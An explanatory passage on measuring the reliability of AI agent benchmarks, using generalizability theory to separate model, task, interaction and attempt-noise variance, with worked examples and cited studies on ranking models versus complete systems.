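A reliability coefficient describes how well a measurement tells certain things apart, called its *object of measurement*. The same set of scores can be used with different objects of measurement. The ICC discussed so far describes how well scores tell tasks apart for a single agent. A high value means that one attempt at each task gives a good indication of which tasks are easy for that agent and which are hard. Readers of a leaderboard want to tell models apart, so they don't treat differences between tasks as signal.

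*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* instead takes agent configurations on the same task as the objects of measurement. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studies benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers. Anand takes the system under test as the object, because the question is whether the benchmark can rank systems. Earlier work of this kind used the test item, which suits questions about the quality of the grading. Hardy and colleagues write that reliability depends on the object, the range of conditions over which a result should hold and the design of the evaluation, so it does not belong "to a benchmark alone".

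### Perfect ICCs without a ranking, and a clear ranking with ICCs of zero

Suppose three models take a benchmark of 400 tasks, and all three always pass the same 200 and always fail the other 200. Each model has a between-task variance of 0.25 and no attempt-to-attempt noise, so its ICC is 1 and its reliability ratio is infinite. But all three have an accuracy of 50% and identical results on every task, so running more attempts or adding more tasks of the same kind would not rank them.

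Suppose three other models pass each task with probability 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. Each model's success rate is the same on all tasks, so its between-task variance, ICC and reliability ratio are all 0. Yet one attempt at each of the 400 tasks separates the models clearly. The variance of a single attempt is 0.25 for the middle model and 0.21 for the other two, so the difference in accuracy between neighboring models has a standard error of √((0.21 + 0.25)/400) = 0.034. The expected difference is 0.2, almost six standard errors, so the chance that two neighbors come out in the wrong order is less than one in a hundred million.

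The other two combinations are also possible. If three models pass 40%, 50% and 60% of the tasks, and each passes the same tasks on every run, they all have an ICC of 1 and a single run ranks them perfectly on those tasks. Three agents that pass or fail each task by coin flip all have an ICC of 0, and they can't be ranked because their true pass rates are equal. The models' ICCs therefore aren't enough to determine whether a benchmark can rank them.

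Real benchmarks contain some tasks on which every contender gets the same result. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five harnesses, or scaffolds, on 18 tasks using small language models. With the smallest model, every harness scored zero on two of the tasks, so any differences between harnesses came from the other 16. The two tasks do no harm in a paired comparison, because the difference on them is always zero, but they still use up attempts. Such tasks can also raise an agent's ICC, as in the previous section's example, even though they don't affect the ranking.

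### Four sources of variance

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, deals with scores that vary for several reasons at once. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), teaching material from an educational measurement society, starts with a design in which every person in a random sample answers every item in a random sample of items. For agents, models take the place of persons and tasks the place of items. If each model makes k attempts at each of n tasks, the theory describes a score as

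score = overall mean + model effect + task effect + interaction + attempt noise

The model effect is how far a model's accuracy is above or below the average model's. The task effect is how much easier or harder a task is than the average task, for models in general. The interaction is whatever else about a model's performance on a particular task persists from attempt to attempt. Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, a model is 0.1 better than average and a task is 0.2 harder than average. The two effects predict a success rate of 0.4. If the model's actual success rate on the task is 0.7, the interaction is +0.3. The Stanford chapter's example of an interaction is a model that has memorized one question.

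The effects have variances σ_M² for models, σ_T² for tasks and σ_MT² for the interaction. The noise variance is σ_W² as before, but averaged over models as well as tasks.

An evaluator who looks at only one agent can't distinguish the task effect from the interaction, because both make some tasks easier for that agent than others. The between-task variance of a typical agent is therefore σ_T² + σ_MT², and its ICC is about

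ρ = (σ_T² + σ_MT²) / (σ_T² + σ_MT² + σ_W²)

The coefficient for ranking models by their accuracy is

Eρ² = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MT²/n + σ_W²/(nk))

The reliability ratio equals the squared correlation between the models' measured accuracies and the accuracies they would have over all tasks of the same kind. Like the ICC, it lies between 0 and 1.

Differences between models affect only the ranking coefficient, and general task difficulty affects only the ICC. Noise lowers both. The interaction raises the ICC but lowers the ranking coefficient, because a model's strengths on particular tasks make its own results predictable but make its rank depend on which tasks are in the benchmark.

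For the three models that pass the same half of the tasks, all the variance comes from task difficulty, so the numerator of Eρ² is zero. For the models with success rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, σ_M² is 0.04 and the noise averages 0.223, so Eρ² is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.223/400) = 0.99. With one task instead of 400, Eρ² would be 0.15.

### When task difficulty cancels, and when it does not

A hard task lowers every model's score by the same amount, the task effect. If all models attempt the same tasks equally often, the average task effect is the same for each model and cancels when we subtract one model's accuracy from another's. The interaction between model and task differs across models, so it remains in the difference.

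*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the condition with two exams. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, the second may have had easier questions. The ten-point gap is stronger evidence that the second candidate is better if both took the same exam.

Task difficulty also matters when the score itself is the result, as when a company wants to know whether a model passes at least 80% of a certain kind of task. Generalizability theory calls the error in that case absolute, and the error in a ranking relative. The absolute error variance is

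(σ_T² + σ_MT²)/n + σ_W²/(nk)

which is the earlier formula for the uncertainty of one agent's accuracy, with the between-task variance written as its two parts. A benchmark can therefore rank models well and still measure each one's accuracy poorly. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on all the benchmarks for which they compared the two.

Wang compared many pairs of language models on the same questions and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the difference between two models with one answer per question is about μ(1 − μ), the variance of one model's own scores. Without shared task difficulty, it would be twice that. About half of the variance therefore cancels, which implies that shared task difficulty makes up about half of the total variance.

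### What one attempt per task hides

Suppose three models attempt four tasks once each.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | pass | pass | pass | fail | 0.75 |
| Model B | pass | pass | fail | fail | 0.50 |
| Model C | pass | fail | fail | fail | 0.25 |

The squared distances of the 12 scores from the overall mean of 0.5 add up to 3. Differences between models account for 0.5 of that and differences between tasks for 1.67, which leaves a remainder of 0.83. Dividing by the degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 for models and 0.83 / 6 = 0.139 for the remainder. The estimate of σ_M² is (0.25 − 0.139) / 4 = 0.028, and the ranking coefficient is 1 − 0.139/0.25 = 0.44. Both results exclude the variation due to task difficulty, which is the largest part of the total.

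The remainder of 0.139 is the sum of the interaction and the noise. Model B failed task 3, which model A passed, but we can't tell from the table whether this was a lasting weakness of model B or bad luck on one attempt. An evaluator can calculate the reliability of this ranking without knowing which it was, because with one attempt per task both variances are divided by the same number of tasks.

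If the remainder is all noise, making five attempts per task would raise the ranking coefficient from 0.44 to 0.80, because the 0.139 would be divided by 20 instead of 4. If it is all interaction, the extra attempts would reproduce the same table and the coefficient would stay at 0.44. The evaluator needs repeated attempts to distinguish noise from interaction, because the spread between attempts by the same model at the same task contains only noise.

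Anand therefore collected three verdicts from each judge on every answer. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies, so the noise seemed to be zero until the response identifiers showed the copying.

Wang measured the two parts separately by drawing several answers to each question. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from random variation in the answers, which puts σ_MT² below a quarter of σ_W². On SWE-bench Verified, for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the other.

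These results qualify the earlier advice that repeats add little. For one agent's accuracy, k attempts at a task are never worth more than 1 + σ_W²/(σ_T² + σ_MT²) independent ones. In a comparison on shared tasks, the difficulty term drops out and the limit becomes

1 + σ_W²/σ_MT²

If the interaction is a quarter of the noise, the limit is 5, so unlimited repeats would cut the variance of the difference to a fifth. Wang works through a similar case for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, two models must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator ignores the pairing and draws one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

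Repeating attempts helps more when the models being compared are similar. Two versions of one model share most of their strengths, so almost all the uncertainty about their difference comes from attempt-to-attempt noise, which repeats reduce. Repeats help much less when each agent can do tasks the other can't, as may be the case for agents from different companies with different tools.

### Ranking models and ranking whole systems

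Agent benchmarks add another complication because a model needs a scaffold to be tested as an agent. Hardy and colleagues applied generalizability theory to nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. They count one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. They asked how reliably each benchmark ranks complete systems (a model with its scaffold) and how reliably it ranks models alone.

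Depending on the benchmark, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models, using the same data. Suppose one model does best in a scaffold that lets it plan and another does best in a simpler one. That difference is useful signal for a company choosing a complete product, but it is error for a researcher who wants to know which model is better in general.

With s scaffolds, the coefficient for ranking models gains a term for the interaction between models and scaffolds, σ_MS²/s. More tasks do not reduce that term. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the coefficient approaches

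σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MS²/s)

On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. This ceiling means that the model–scaffold interaction, even after averaging over scaffolds, has about 5.5 times the variance of the models themselves. Unlimited tasks would not raise reliability by more than 0.1 on any of the nine benchmarks.

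A model can also be especially good at one benchmark. If the aim is to rank models on agentic work in general, this also counts as error, and only using a wider range of benchmarks averages it out. *AI Cartography* (2026) likewise treats interactions between models and benchmarks as error when it considers rankings by average score over six benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of drawing them all from one, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running the complete set costs over $47,000, and they estimate that a balanced selection of tasks costing about $19,000 would be about as reliable.

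They also checked their pooled estimates against four benchmarks they had left out. The estimates predicted the models' order on these benchmarks better than a plain average of scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. Three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

The contrast between systems and models is probably real, but the exact values for models are uncertain. Six of the nine benchmarks used only two scaffolds and the other three used three, too few to estimate well how much scaffolds matter. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between the rankings that two scaffolds produce is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Repeated attempts were rare, so attempt-to-attempt noise can't be separated from the interaction of task, model and scaffold. The coefficients are also on the log-odds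 scale, so they can't be compared directly with ones calculated from pass rates.

### Similar models, few models and saturated tasks

The ranking coefficient depends on which models take part, just as the ICC depends on which tasks do. Mustahsan and colleagues ran eight setups on 50 FRAMES questions, and the variance of the setups' accuracies is 0.0246. The paper does not give the interaction variance, σ_MT², but we can estimate a range for it. Wang's rule of thumb implies about 0.04, and the correlation of 0.42 between two coding agents, borrowed in the previous section, implies about 0.09. On those assumptions, the ranking of the eight setups has a reliability between 0.93 and 0.97.

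Four of the eight agents have accuracies between 62% and 68%. The variance of these four accuracies is 0.0008, which is less than the 0.0009 to 0.0019 that error alone should produce. The estimate of σ_M² is therefore negative, and the estimated reliability is 0. Limiting the comparison to these four does not change how consistent each agent is. Their ICCs range from 0.66 to 0.74, while GPT-5, whose accuracy is furthest above the rest, has the lowest ICC of the eight.

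Anand found the same effect in a larger experiment with 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each). On two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, differences between systems made up only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in single scores. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share was 1.9% to 4.2% on three of the four sets of questions.

A benchmark can rank models reliably even when they account for a small share of the variance, as long as the rest averages out over tasks. If models account for 4% of the variance and 100 tasks average out all the rest, Eρ² is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0096) = 0.81. Some variance, however, does not shrink as tasks are added. In Anand's experiment, particular judges tended to favor particular systems, which limits how reliable any ranking by a single judge can be. For MT-Bench, that limit was 0.60 with a panel that included a deliberately weak judge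 and 0.80 with six current judges.

Tasks that are far too easy or far too hard have another effect. The Stanford chapter gives a formula for reliability at one level of ability:

1 − 1/(I × σ_p²)

where σ_p² is the variance of the models' abilities in log-odds and I is the sum of p(1 − p) over the tasks for a model at that level. Take 100 equally difficult tasks and a σ_p² of 1. Around a model that passes half the tasks, the reliability is 0.96. Around one that passes 90%, it is 0.89, and around one that passes 99%, it is zero. The same happens at 1%, so a set of tasks that nearly defeats every model can't rank them, even if the full benchmark ranks them well.

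Selecting tasks that separate the systems can help. Anand kept the questions on which a separate judge's scores varied most between systems, and differences between systems then made up 16.6% of the variance, close to the 19.2% on Arena-Hard, the best of the public sets in the study. But such a selection may not carry over to new tasks. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* compared 18 families of tasks with new families built to the same pattern. The correlation between how well the old and new families separated the harnesses was only 0.20. With 18 pairs, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the result doesn't prove that selection fails, but it is a reason to test selected tasks again.

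The number of models also limits the precision of the estimate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated a coefficient of 0.25 for five models on safety benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. Reasonable changes to the analysis gave estimates from 0.00 to 0.58. With five models, the estimate of σ_M² has only four degrees of freedom, so even if the models' scores had no error, the 95% interval for that variance would run from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate.

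Anand avoids the problem by reporting the smallest difference between two systems that would be significant. In the notation for agents it is

1.96 × √(2 × [σ_MT²/n + σ_W²/(nk)])

The smallest significant difference between two systems does not depend on σ_M², the variance between systems, so it can be precise when Eρ² is not. In Anand's data, its interval was about ±7%, while the uncertainty in σ_M² exceeded 100%. For the four close setups on FRAMES, the smallest significant difference is between 8.5 and 12 percentage points. Their scores span only 6 points, so no two of them differ significantly.

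### Signal-to-noise ratios between models

Hardy and colleagues convert the ranking coefficient into a signal-to-noise ratio, σ_M² divided by the error variance, which has no upper bound. It equals Eρ²/(1 − Eρ²), the same conversion that turns ρ into λ. Their reliabilities of 0.148 to 0.841 for models become ratios of 0.17 to 5.3, and those for systems become 14 to 166. Unlike λ, this ratio takes the spread between models as its signal, not the spread between tasks. It also describes a whole evaluation rather than a single attempt, so it rises as tasks are added (up to the ceiling).

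*Signal and Noise* also uses the spread between models as the signal in its ratio, measured as the largest relative gap between any two models. The noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over the last few checkpoints of its training, divided by the mean. For models with about a billion parameters, the ratio was 27.9 on TriviaQA (general knowledge), 9.8 on MMLU and 1.2 on GSM8K (school mathematics).

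The researchers tested how well the ratio predicts whether comparisons between small models carry over to large ones. They took existing small and large models, each trained on one of 25 collections of text, and counted how often two collections ranked in the same order with the small models as with the large ones. Across benchmarks, that share had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio, though there are clear exceptions. In one comparison, TriviaQA had nearly three times the ratio of MMLU, but small models predicted the order correctly for 68% of pairs on TriviaQA and 89% on MMLU.

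This ratio differs from λ in more than its object. It divides one spread by another, not one variance by another, so doubling the gaps between models doubles it, whereas doubling the differences between an agent's task success rates quadruples λ. The largest gap also tends to grow with the number of models. If 25 equally good models had independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the expected gap between the best and the worst would still be about 3.9 standard deviations. A corrected estimate of λ averages about zero when there is only noise. (GSM8K's ratio can be as low as 1.2 because the noise comes from successive checkpoints, not from the final scores that determine the gap.)

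*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese language models, defines the signal-to-noise ratio in yet another way, as one model's mean score divided by the standard deviation of its score across checkpoints. A model that averages 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points has a ratio of 30, even if every other model also averages 60%. The ratio can show that a benchmark gives steady results during training, but it does not measure differences between models.

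| Ratio | Signal | Noise | Value if all models are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability ratio λ | variance of one agent's success rates across tasks | variance between attempts at a task | any value from 0 up |
| Eρ²/(1 − Eρ²) | variance between models | variance of errors that can change their order | 0 |
| Largest gap over checkpoint noise | gap between the best and worst model, relative to the mean | standard deviation across checkpoints, relative to the mean | usually above 0, and higher with more models |
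| Mean over checkpoint noise | one model's mean score | standard deviation of that score across checkpoints | any value from 0 up |
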